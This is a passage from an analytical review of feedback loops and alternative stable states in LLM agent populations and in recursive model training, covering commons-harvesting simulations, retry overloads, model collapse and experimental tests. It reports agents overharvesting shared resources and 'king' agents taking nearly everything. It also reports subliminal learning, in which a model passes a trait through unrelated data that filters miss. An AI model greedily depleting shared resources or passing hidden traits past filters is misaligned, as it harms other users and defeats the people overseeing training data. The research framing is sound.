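Agents seem to have overharvested partly because they failed to calculate the effect on the resource. Survival improved significantly when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone overharvested. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which tells agents that the resource will decrease next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. If one sentence can change how agents harvest, a collapse without it is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a better prompt.

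Piatti and colleagues also gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a sustainable pattern, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs in 15. In one run that survived, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, then reduced it after the others talked to it. This suggests that a sustainable pattern can survive some disturbance, but it doesn't show what a group would do after the resource had been depleted.

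### Larger groups, unequal power and agents that write laws

GovSim's successors use newer models and change one feature at a time. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in words and then turn them into code, which made it practical to run groups of up to 256 agents. In their resource game, every agent takes a share of the current stock, and unrestrained agents take twice as much as restrained ones.

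Because the harvest is proportional, this game has no tipping threshold as long as the mix of behaviour stays the same. If a share c of agents holds back, a nearly empty pool is multiplied by about 1.5c each round, so it recovers when c is above two thirds. When 80% hold back, the pool settles at 62.5% of capacity from any starting level above zero. Two stable states would require agents to hold back less when the stock is low. The strategies did respond mainly to the stock, but at least one set, Claude's selfish strategies, seems to have responded in the opposite direction. These strategies started aggressively and appeared to hold back more in later rounds, when the stock was probably running out.

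Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users who scored higher. With groups of four, welfare in the resource game ended 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, it ended at 15%, and only 19% of users still wanted their agents to serve the group. Selfish strategies spread because, in large groups, agents that held back were almost never grouped with others that did too. An exhausted pool didn't cause the drop, since every game began with a full one. For both group sizes, the standard error over 100 runs rounds to zero, so runs with the same group size ended at nearly the same welfare. This gives no sign of two stable states, although runs that started with almost everyone selfish, or almost nobody, would be a better test.

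One agent with enough power can cause a collapse even without feedback. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool worth $120 that doubled each round up to its limit. When the agents had equal power, five of six models sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a king, which moved last and could take everything left. Only GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run, and GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of 96% of what remained, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Across all eleven models Borah tested, unequal power reduced the survival rate by up to 87.3%.

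*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes closer to the fixed catch in the fishery example. Each of five agents needs seven units per round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings drops out permanently. The group's needs therefore stay at 35 units as the stock shrinks, which puts the threshold at 70 in a lake of 100. Agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In a lake with enough fish, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake's capacity fell to 56, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

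At a capacity of 56, the lake can replace at most 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents. Three agents need 21, so their threshold is a stock of 42. If a group shrinks to three while the stock is 50, the lake recovers, but at a stock of 40 they still deplete it unless they have savings. The timing of removals in the experiment fits this. All seven runs with a first removal in the first three rounds lasted to the end without starvation, compared with one of six with a first removal in round 6 or later. Rehm warns that the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with. In most runs, the agents proposed removals but voted them down.

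### A community with an estimated threshold

Unlike the fishery studies, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point. Its simulated communities began with between 3 and 33 residents, all GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in factories, ate about one unit of output a day, and could give, steal or invest in new residents. For each community size, the researchers estimated the average change in the number of residents, which is a form of response curve.

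The curve had a stable community size and a tipping threshold 19 residents below it. When prompts told half of the agents to disregard others' needs, the gap shrank to 5.4 residents, so a much smaller loss would have started a collapse. The rules prevent an extinct community from recovering, but they don't set the threshold above extinction. The threshold is therefore better evidence of two stable states than a final collapse in a fishery.

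The evidence still isn't conclusive. Zhang and colleagues designed the production rule so that small workforces would struggle to get started. With their settings, though, a lone worker receives 18% of a factory's capacity, while each of eight workers receives 8%, so small workforces are better off per head. The threshold probably has another source. It may arise because community size alone doesn't determine what happens next. A community that has shrunk to ten through hunger has used up its savings, while one that started with ten still has about a week's supply, so a single curve for both would mix two different responses.

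### The energy reserve

Among the 2026 experiments, *Draining the Energy Commons* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues is the most informative about recovery. Four agents each manage an electricity supply with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Together they fall 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short each round, which they can cover from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. They can also reduce their use, contribute some of their surplus to the reserve, or buy from the grid as a last resort. They can't communicate or see what the others do, and are prompted to keep their own supply going.

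The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. Let K be its capacity and ρ the agents' shortage divided by the fastest possible regrowth. If the agents always draw their full shortage and contribute nothing, and the capacity doesn't wear down, the reserve has fixed points at

S = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.8, the reserve has a stable equilibrium at 43 kWh and a tipping threshold at 17 kWh. At ρ = 1, the two merge at 30 kWh. Above ρ = 1, the reserve runs down from any level.

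The agents behaved much as this formula suggests. Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve at ρ = 0.8 and, with minor exceptions, at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1.2, 29 of 30 runs emptied it within 24 rounds. Even at ρ = 1.2, a planner acting for the whole group could have kept the reserve at its most productive level by contributing and cutting use. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would have done so if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

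In the first 12 rounds at ρ = 1.2, GPT agents requested an average of about 9.5 kWh per round and Grok agents about 10.2, slightly less than their shortage of 11. Only the Gemini agents requested more than their shortage, at about 13.6. Panic therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the depletion. On average, the GPT and Grok agents came close to the fixed catch in the fishery example, where agents don't cut back enough as the stock falls. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but made no clear difference for the other two models.

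These results don't yet show two stable states, because the full and empty reserves occurred under different conditions and every run started at 30 kWh. At ρ = 0.8, that is above the calculated threshold of 17 kWh. An experimenter could start the same agents at 10 kWh with ρ = 0.8. The agents preserve the reserve when it starts at 30 kWh, so if they drained it when it started at 10 kWh, both outcomes would occur under the same conditions.

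### Has anyone tried to restore a pool?

Nobody seems to have refilled a pool after a collapse to see what the agents would do. In most studies the rules leave no room for a recovery:

| Study | What happens after a collapse |
|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Nobody can harvest again once the stock is below 5 |
| Borah | The pool becomes zero once less than $12 remains |
| Rehm | The run ends |
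| Willis and colleagues | An empty pool stays empty, but a low one can regrow |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | An empty reserve refills only if agents contribute |

The energy reserve comes closest to a recovery test, because the agents could have rebuilt it. It first ran empty after an average of 14 to 20 rounds, depending on the model, which left roughly four to ten rounds for a recovery. No group restored it. An agent that contributed alone would have added energy that the other three could draw, so it had little reason to lead. In Tilman and colleagues' terms, the incentive to lead an environmental movement was probably negative.

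But these agents had only a few rounds left, and their shortage still exceeded the fastest possible regrowth. A clearer experiment would refill the pool to 80% after a collapse and leave everything else unchanged, including the agents' memories. If the agents preserved the refilled pool, the low stock had been keeping them in the depleted state. If they emptied it again, depletion was probably the only stable state for those agents, and refilling the pool would only delay another collapse. A third group could start with the same pool but no memory of the collapse, to show whether experiencing it had changed how the other agents harvest.

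### How retries can keep a service overloaded

A server that is busy now can be free a second later, so computing capacity can't run out the way a fish stock can. A service can still have a second stable state if failed requests create more requests. Bronson and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2022) described *metastable failures*, in which a service stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone, often because of retries.

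Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and users send 700 new ones per second. Each user waits a few seconds for an answer, then retries once. The example depends on a failed request using as much capacity as a successful one, because the server keeps working on it after the user has stopped waiting. Suppose also that a lasting overload makes the queue so long that every answer comes too late.

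In normal operation the load is 700 requests per second and nothing fails. If a short burst pushes the load above 1,000 for long enough, all requests start to fail, and users send 700 retries per second on top of the 700 new requests. This brings the load to 1,400, so requests keep failing and users keep retrying. The service therefore has stable states at loads of 700 and 1,400, with a tipping threshold at 1,000. A brief drop in capacity could also move it from the first state to the second.

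The overload continues even though demand has stayed at its normal level of 700 new requests per second. With one retry per failure, the service can receive twice as many requests as there are new ones, so new requests would have to fall below 500 per second for the total to fit within its capacity. Before the overload, the service could have handled up to 1,000 new requests per second. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis, as in the shallow lakes that turned murky.

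The result depends on how much capacity failed requests use. If the server could reject excess requests without using any capacity, it would always complete 1,000 requests per second during an overload. Users want only 700 answers per second, so the backlog would clear and the overload would be temporary. In the example, a complete failure can sustain itself only if each failed request uses more than 1,000/1,400, or about 71%, of the capacity that a successful one uses. A server that discards requests whose users have already given up can therefore remove the second state without additional hardware.

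Limits on retries instead reduce the load that failures add. If users send r retries per new request when everything fails, the load during an overload is 700(1 + r), which stays below 1,000 as long as r is below 0.43. Capping retries at 10% of new requests would limit the load to 770, so the overloaded state would no longer exist and the service would recover from any burst.

Waiting longer before each retry can prevent a burst of failed requests from pushing the service into a lasting overload, but it can't end an overload that already sustains itself. If 1,000 failed requests all return in the same second, they join 700 new ones and overload the service again. Spread over ten seconds, they add only 100 requests per second, which the service can handle. But during a lasting overload, 700 more requests fail every second, so 700 delayed retries also arrive every second and the load stays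 at 1,400 requests per second.

### Could AI agents cause such an overload?

Agents on the same model may be especially likely to retry at the same time. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two identical agents collect coloured balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. With randomness turned off, the pair never completed the task, because after each collision both agents revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help. More randomness led them to choose differently on some steps, but not reliably. Similarly, agents that wait the same amount of time after an error message could all return to a service at once.

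This would explain repeated bursts, but a lasting overload also requires enough retries per failure. Agents could easily produce them if retries multiply across layers. If an agent repeats a failed tool call once, and the software that makes the call also repeats each failed request once, every task causes up to four requests instead of two. In the example, the load during an overload would then be 2,800 requests per second, and new tasks would have to fall below 250 per second before the service recovered. But an agent that waits for its result before starting the next task sends fewer new requests while the service is down, which weakens the loop.

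There seems to be no documented case of retries by AI agents keeping a service down after the original trigger had gone. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went down when crawlers collecting training data sent them too much traffic. The crawlers' ordinary requests may have caused the whole overload, in which case it would have ended when the crawling stopped. Willis and colleagues also describe, but only as an illustration, many assistants sharing an interface with a usage limit, where heavy use slows everyone down.

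An operator could measure how much agents retry by making a test service reject every call and counting the further calls they make for each task. With a capacity of 1,000 calls and a demand of 700, an average above 0.43 further calls per task would make a lasting overload possible. The count should include calls that an agent decides to make on its own, because a retry limit in the calling software doesn't stop the agent from starting the same call again.

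## Can training on other agents' outputs fix a population in one state?

Agents leave text on the web, and developers train later models on it. In this slow loop, the population state is the mix of outputs in the training pool. The loop can create alternative stable states if each generation makes common outputs more common, or if users come to like whatever models produce. Copying alone only leads to drift. Enough fresh data in every round leaves only one stable state. No experiment seems to have shown lock-in in a realistic training pipeline yet.

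### Losing rare outputs by chance

*Model collapse* is the loss of the original data's variety when models are trained repeatedly on generated data. The simplest cause is chance. Suppose 20% of 10,000 training texts contain a phrase, a new model learns that frequency exactly, and 10,000 texts it generates replace the old ones. The expected share is still 20%, but the actual count will be slightly higher or lower, and the next model learns the new frequency. These errors accumulate until the phrase is in every text or in none.

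Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the phrase takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, here 20%, and otherwise disappears. The gain is 1 everywhere, as it is when ratings attract buyers in exact proportion, so populations can end up permanently different without having alternative stable states. A lost phrase can't come back by itself, because no later model is trained on it, but if someone adds it again, only chance can remove it.

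The loss is also slow for common words. A word that occurred 1,000 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, while a word that occurred once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first. Suresh and colleagues also studied models that learn a bell curve. The curve's spread shrinks to almost nothing after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, and its average settles at a different value in every run.

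If a share r of each training set is fresh data from the original source, the gain falls from 1 to 1 − r. The original mix is then the only stable state, and lost phrases can return.

Counting the outputs in a category can miss some of the damage, though. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models for six rounds on fresh photos of clothing and accessories mixed with the previous model's output, part of which they had deliberately distorted. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had pushed other images into the category and scattered the typical ones. Tests for recovery should therefore measure more than the size of a category.

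### How sharpening creates a second state

Language models often generate text at a temperature T below 1. This setting raises each output's probability to the power a = 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which makes likely outputs even more likely. For example, if there are two possible outputs and a = 1.2 (a temperature of about 0.83), an output with a probability of 60% appears 62% of the time. A model trained on those texts learns a probability of 62% for that output and, at the same temperature, produces it 64% of the time.

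Suppose there are N possible outputs, and a share r of each training set is fresh data spread evenly over them. The share p_i of output i then becomes

next p_i = (1 − r)·p_i^a / Σ_j p_j^a + r/N.

When all outputs are equally common, the gain is (1 − r)a. The even state is therefore stable if r is above 1 − 1/a, which equals 1 − T. This is the same condition as for independent agents in a conforming group.

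Other stable states can exist at the same time. For 50 outputs and a = 1.2, the formula gives:

| Fresh data r | Even state (2% each) | Tipping threshold for one output | Share of the dominant output if one takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | unstable | none | 86% |
| 20% | stable | 3% | 68% |
| 30% | stable | 9.5% | 44% |
| 40% | stable | none | no output can dominate |

At r = 20%, the population has 51 stable states: the even one, and one for each of the 50 outputs that could dominate. An output only has to rise from 2%, its share in the even state, to just over 3% to take over. The takeover would be slow. An output that starts at 4% takes 18 generations to double and 34 to pass 60%.

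The population also shows hysteresis. The even state becomes unstable when fresh data fall below 17%, but once one output dominates, it remains dominant until fresh data exceed 34%. If a developer let the fresh share fall to 10% and then raised it back to 30%, one output would still make up 44% of the total.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that there are only 50 possible outputs. With 50,000, the even state still needs only 17% fresh data, but a dominant output can persist until fresh data reach about 75%. The second is that the fresh data are evenly spread, which real text never is. If one of the 50 outputs makes up 5% of the fresh data and r is 20%, a population that starts out even doesn't stay even. Sharpening amplifies the imbalance until that output's share reaches about 69%.

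### Does this collapse come without warning?

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, analysed this map and tested it on a tiny language model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, which they trained repeatedly on its own output. They measured variety by entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally common. When they increased the sharpening and then reduced it again, the model's entropy at a given level of sharpening depended on whether sharpening was rising or falling. The difference was as large as 2.92, where the maximum possible entropy is 3.91. As the map predicts, the model could be in either state in a narrow range just below the point where the even state loses stability. Reaching that point took about 15% more sharpening than predicted.

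This is fairly good evidence that a real, though very small, neural network can have two stable states. It also contradicts the same paper's remark that the even state attracts every starting point as long as it is stable.

Truong and Truong's stability condition implies that the collapse gives advance warning, because the gain of the even state approaches 1 at the point of collapse and small deviations take longer and longer to fade. With a = 1.2, a deviation halves in about 2 generations at 40% fresh data, 17 at 20%, and 173 at 17%. Truong and Truong claim there is no warning because the jump is sudden and recovery times stay finite right up to it, but a slowdown can still precede a sudden jump.

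The claim still has some merit. Entropy hardly changes when a few outputs become slightly more common, so a developer who tracks only entropy could miss the slowdown. The tipping threshold also moves towards the even state as the gain rises, so a chance fluctuation could start a takeover while the even state is still stable. Tracking how quickly individual outputs return to their usual share would be more informative than tracking entropy alone.

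### When users choose what the next model learns

People share some outputs and discard others, and a model trained on what remains learns their choices. Suppose their tastes never change, and each round their selection raises the odds of their favorite kind of output against the rest by 10%. Its share of the pool would grow from 1% to 99% in just under 100 rounds, and would approach 100% from any other nonzero starting share too. Selection by a fixed taste is therefore a bias, which leads to a single stable state.

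The outcome changes if users' preferences follow what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who choose among generated candidates while their preferences move towards the average output. They prove that, without outside data, each output that users can distinguish from the others has its own stable state, in which the model produces only that output and users like only that output. An output reaches this state if it has a large enough early lead in both the pool and users' preferences. If users can't tell two outputs apart, neither is stable against the other, and the balance between them can drift.

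The experiments are less convincing than the proof. The researchers trained an image model on ten classes of pictures for 20 rounds, with a program in place of the users. When the program started with a preference for aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95%. When it started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most 18% over the whole run. A program with a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have produced nearly the same result. Starting with equal preferences and a small surplus of one class would better test whether the loop itself causes lock-in.

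When 90% of each training set came from real, evenly distributed pictures, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever preference the program started with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data of this kind leaves a single stable state, but at the experiment's settings their proof applies only if fewer than one example in a billion is synthetic.

According to the model's equations, with ten equally distinct classes at the same settings, the even mix is unstable below 33% reference data. Between 33% and 57%, both the even mix and dominance by a single class are stable. Above 57%, only the even mix is stable, so the 90% used in the experiment was probably far more than necessary.

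The choice of data a developer adds also matters. In another test, the aim was to keep each of four classes above 8%. Reference data that included more of the endangered classes achieved this when they made up only a third of each training set, while evenly spread data failed at half. The total cost was slightly higher with the first approach because examples of the endangered classes were more expensive.

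### Replacing old data or keeping it

Many studies of model collapse assume that each model's output replaces the previous training data. A developer can instead keep all the earlier data and add the new output to it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) compares the two approaches for a model that learns its training data perfectly and generates text without sharpening the learned distribution.

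Suppose the first model has learned something wrong, and 10% of the data added in each round are fresh and correct. If the developer discards the old data, the error halves about every 7 rounds. If the developer keeps the old data, the error halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool. Both cases lead to the same state. In Hardt's model, the fresh share can shrink over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not.

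Keeping old data slows damage and repair equally. In the example with 50 outputs and 20% fresh data, an output took 34 generations to rise from 4% to 60% when each generation's texts replaced the last. If every generation's texts stay in the pool, the pool would have to grow more than a trillionfold for the same rise. The stable states are the same, but the population would never reach the second one in practice. This may be why studies that accumulate data generally find no collapse. A pool already dominated by one output would also take just as long to recover, unless the developer deleted part of it.

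### Models that train on each other

The analysis so far assumes that a single model wrote the pool, but the web contains the output of many. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) trained three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m, on different material, two on sets of science questions and one on school mathematics problems. In each of 15 rounds, the models wrote new text, and all three trained on a mixture that could include text from every model.

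When generated text made up half of the training data, training on each other's outputs spread useful knowledge between the models and made them more alike. One model's error on another's speciality fell from about 3 to about 2, which matched the specialist's.

In the mathematical version, which uses simple linear models, the models converge to a single limit under fairly mild conditions, as long as less than 100% of the data is generated. At 100%, random errors grow steadily and the models never settle, which is the drift described above. But linear models can't sharpen their outputs, so this version excludes a second stable state by design. The experiment doesn't test for one either, because all runs began with the same three specialists. Runs that begin with one specialist dominating the pool would show whether its dominance lasts.

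*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a condition for stability when each model trains on the outputs of some of the others. A small change in one model's output changes the models that train on it, then the models that train on those, and may eventually return to the first. If a change in model A is 1.5 times as large when it reaches model B, and B's change is half as large when it reaches A, the round trip multiplies the original change by 0.75 and it fades. If the second factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the round trip multiplies the change by 1.2 and it grows.

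Several cycles can together amplify a change even if each one alone would shrink it. If two models each pass on 0.6 of a change to themselves and 0.6 to each other, every cycle has a product below 1. But when both models shift by the same amount in the same direction, each receives 1.2 times that shift in the next round. The condition therefore uses the growth rate of the whole network (the spectral radius of the matrix of these factors). A value below 1 guarantees stability, but a higher value doesn't prove instability because the factors are upper bounds.

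This result is about whether a given state is stable, not how many stable states exist. In the experiments, four image models exchanged outputs through networks with different layouts. Image quality generally fell as the share of generated data rose, and models with different real data became more similar when the links between them were denser or stronger. The researchers tracked how the models changed from one starting point but didn't examine whether they could settle into a different state.

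*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that two interacting models have a single stable state if both train on enough real data. That state isn't necessarily a good one. When people select one model's outputs according to their preferences, the selected data also change the other model, whose outputs feed back into the first. Under some conditions, more selection leaves the first model further from what its users want.

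### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering training data may not stop every trait that one model can pass to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

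Agents on one base model could therefore influence their successors through text that looks harmless to a human reader or a filter. But one successful transfer doesn't show that a trait would last. If each generation inherited 80% of the previous one's preference, only about 11% would be left after ten generations. For a second stable state to exist, a strong preference would have to be passed on in full while a weak one faded, so that both the presence and the absence of the trait survived small disturbances. An experimenter could test this by varying the strength of the first model's preference and plotting the second model's preference against it.

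### Predictions that change what they predict

Models can also affect their future training data without writing any of it. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the customer becomes more likely to default, and the next model learns from the result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. A model is *performatively stable*, or a fixed point of the loop, if retraining on the data that result from its use gives back the same model. They show that retraining converges to such a point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error used in training meets certain conditions. In the terms used here, the gain is then below 1.

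Hardt asks what happens when the response is strong. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the ones with high predictions more prominently, so that

next prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current prediction.

The only stable state is the one where the prediction equals the quality. A bad video that starts with a high prediction eventually loses its advantage, but losing nine tenths of it takes about 22 retrainings. If the factor were above 1 instead of 0.9, predictions would grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions prevents this and still leaves the videos ranked by quality.

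This is reassuring only as far as the straight line holds. A straight line crosses the diagonal at most once, unless the two coincide, so the formula can't produce two stable states, however strong the feedback. Hardt also covers yes-or-no outcomes, where the line applies to the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no):

next log-odds = s + β × current log-odds.

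In this formula, s is the part that doesn't depend on the model. If β is above 1 and training includes no penalty, probabilities above some threshold move towards 100% and those below it move towards 0%, so two outcomes are possible. A larger s only shifts the threshold. Sharpening two competing outputs follows this formula exactly, with s = 0 and β = 1/T. Mixing a fixed share of fresh data into each round works better than a larger s because it also limits how far the probabilities can go.

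### How close do real training pipelines come?

Developers don't usually replace all their data with generated text. Vu and colleagues reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that developers reused old data and added new text from the web. Descriptions published after 2023 give few details. Vu and colleagues think that most developers keep a roughly constant-size sample of old and new data. If the original human text keeps a fixed share of that sample, it acts as fresh data in every round.

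On the open web, the fresh share still looks high enough to keep a varied mix stable. Visokay and colleagues estimate that if a developer filtered nothing out, about 76% of the pages collected would contain no AI-generated or AI-edited text. The even state in the sharpening example needs a fresh share of only 17%. If the AI share kept growing at its recent pace, the fresh share would take about seven years to fall to 17%.

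It is less clear whether a dominant pattern could persist if something else established it. In the example, ruling this out took more than 34% fresh data with 50 possible outputs and more than 75% with 50,000. The web's 76% is barely above the higher threshold. The comparison is rough because not all of the text on an AI-edited page comes from a model, models write at different temperatures, and people correct what they publish. On some topics, most recent text may also come from models, which would make the fresh share much lower than the average.

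Many developers also train on generated data deliberately. As Wei, Zhang and Zhang note, Orca was trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3's training relied heavily on text from larger models. The share of generated data in such training can be high, but the influence is mostly from larger models to smaller ones. A feedback loop would form only if the larger models' successors were trained on the smaller models' output.

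A company that repeatedly trains a model on its own best-rated answers comes closer to the conditions for lock-in. If the ratings come from a fixed test, such as whether a program runs correctly, they act as a constant bias towards one state. If they come from users who have grown used to the model's style, or from another model trained on its answers, the standard changes with the outputs, as in the model with drifting preferences. The company could measure the strength of this loop by training small models on pools in which 2%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the answers follow one template. It would then run its usual selection on their outputs and record how common the template is among the selected answers.

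## How can a second stable state be told from a slow recovery?

A population that is recovering very slowly looks, for a while, just like one that has settled into a second stable state. Researchers can try to tell them apart with five tests, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: look for two clusters of outcomes, start identical populations in different states, disturb a population and wait to see whether it returns, sweep the conditions up and down, or measure the response curve. Each test can suggest a second stable state where there is none.

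### Two clusters of outcomes

Suppose an operator runs a hundred agent teams and finds that about half mostly cheat and about half are mostly honest, with few in between. Two stable states would produce this pattern, but so would two kinds of team, for example if half still ran on an older model. Even small differences between the teams can produce it, as in the mixture of agents with opposite biases described earlier.

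A sudden change over time is equally ambiguous. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, point out that a steep but continuous response or a long cycle can look like a shift between stable states. The often-cited "regime shifts" in the northern Pacific, for example, appeared in longer records to be part of a regular long cycle. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) also concluded that field observations can only hint at alternative stable states.

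Clusters are stronger evidence of alternative stable states when the runs share identical conditions. Agent experiments come close to this, but a random seed may set some of the conditions as well as chance events, as it may have done with the scrambled labels in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*.

### Different starts

A better test starts some populations with everyone on opinion A and others with everyone on B, and keeps everything else the same. If they end up in different states, there may be two stable states, or the experiment may have been too short. Near a stable state, a deviation halves about every

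0.69 / (1 − gain)

updates per agent. That is 1.4 updates at a gain of 0.5, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. The experimenter usually doesn't know the gain in advance, so no fixed waiting time is safe.

Running populations from starting points near the middle helps to tell the two apart. If populations that start at 45% move down on average and those that start at 55% move up, there must be a tipping threshold between them. If there were only one stable state, both groups would move in the same direction when it lay outside that range, and towards each other when it lay inside. This reasoning assumes that one number describes the population. If agents also have memories, those memories can drive two populations apart for a while even if both eventually reach the same state.

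### A temporary push

Of the available tests, pushing a settled population and then removing the push is closest to what an operator faces after an incident. If the wait afterward is too short, a slow recovery can look like a second stable state. The same error can occur if part of the push remains. For example, if fifty manipulative accounts post a thousand messages and the operator deletes only the accounts, the other agents still read the messages. The changed opinion may then last only because the messages are still influencing them.

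In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, the only thing that remained of the stubborn agents' influence was the other agents' current answers, which makes the result easier to interpret. Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a second stable state if their push is too small to reach the threshold.

### Why a fast sweep draws a loop

De Marzo and colleagues raised the number of stubborn agents and then lowered it. In a sweep like this, a group with two stable states changes its opinion at one number on the way up and a different number on the way down, so a plot of the group's opinion against the number of stubborn agents forms a loop.

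A group with one stable state also produces a loop if the sweep is too fast, because its opinion lags behind the number of stubborn agents in both directions. If that number changes by v in the time each agent updates once, the lag for small deviations is about v/(1 − gain) stubborn agents each way. Halving the speed halves the width of this false loop. A loop caused by two stable states also narrows a little in a slower sweep, but it keeps a minimum width.

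De Marzo and colleagues waited 50 steps after each change before measuring. In their general description, a time step is one randomly chosen agent updating its opinion. If the sweeps use the same definition, about 18 of the 50 agents would not have updated before measurement began, because some agents would be chosen more than once.

The table shows how much this could matter. It gives what the standard model predicts, ignoring chance, when a sweep passes the point with no stubborn agents. The sweep goes from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other in steps of five, and neither group has a bias.

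| Conformity β | Stable states | Steps before measuring | Support for A, sweeping up | Support for A, sweeping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | one, at 50% | 50 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.9 | one, at 50% | 500 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | two, at 2% and 98% | 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | two, at 2% and 98% | 500 | 2% | 98% |

In the faster sweep, the group with one stable state doesn't cross 50% until about nine stubborn agents are on the other side. (This is fewer than the formula gives, because the gain is lower far from an even split.) The group with two stable states would flip at between nine and ten in an extremely slow sweep, so you can't tell the two groups apart from the crossing point alone.

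The shape of the loop is more informative. The sudden jumps on the gender pair point to two stable states, since a lagging group would have drifted gradually. The separate experiment with temporary stubborn agents also points to two stable states. But the sweep may have placed the thresholds too far out. For pairs near the boundary, one update per agent is far too few, since a group can take 14 to 44 updates per agent to pass the point where a stable state has just disappeared. Repeating the sweeps with 500 and 5,000 steps would settle most of these cases. In small groups, though, chance flips can hide a real loop when the sweep is very slow.

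### What the response curve can miss

Researchers can measure the response curve instead of waiting to see whether the population recovers, but they can mistake a steep curve for evidence of two stable states. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that agents in social networks barely responded to low peer pressure, shifted sharply at a threshold that differed between models, and then levelled off. As described earlier, such an S-shaped curve may still cross the diagonal only once.

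Even three crossings can wrongly suggest two stable states if the experiment leaves out part of the loop. Schröder and colleagues raise this objection to ecological studies that demonstrated one self-reinforcing interaction and inferred two stable states, although other interactions might have outweighed it. Similarly, an agent might conform when shown an invented list, but at work it also gets corrections from its user, which might outweigh the list's influence. The curve is most convincing when it predicts what whole populations do from different starting states, as it did for De Marzo and colleagues.

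### What happened when ecologists checked

Ecologists had the idea of alternative stable states long before they had good tests for it. Connell and Sousa reviewed the early claims in 1983 and found no good evidence of multiple stable states in natural communities that people weren't exploiting. They proposed a minimum standard, which Schröder and colleagues adopted. The contrasting states must occur in the same environment, and each must last until all the original individuals have been replaced at least once.

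Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments that could in principle meet this standard. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 found none:

| Test | Alternative states found | None found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep up and down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Push, then wait | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Different starts | 6 | 2 | 5 |
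| Identical replicates that might diverge | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The only conclusive sweep used baker's yeast. Alternative states appeared in 10 of 12 conclusive laboratory experiments but only 3 of 9 in the field. Field experiments may be harder to do well, or natural variability may prevent populations from settling. If variability is the reason, two stable states may also be less common in AI agent populations outside controlled simulations, which provide nearly all the evidence for them.

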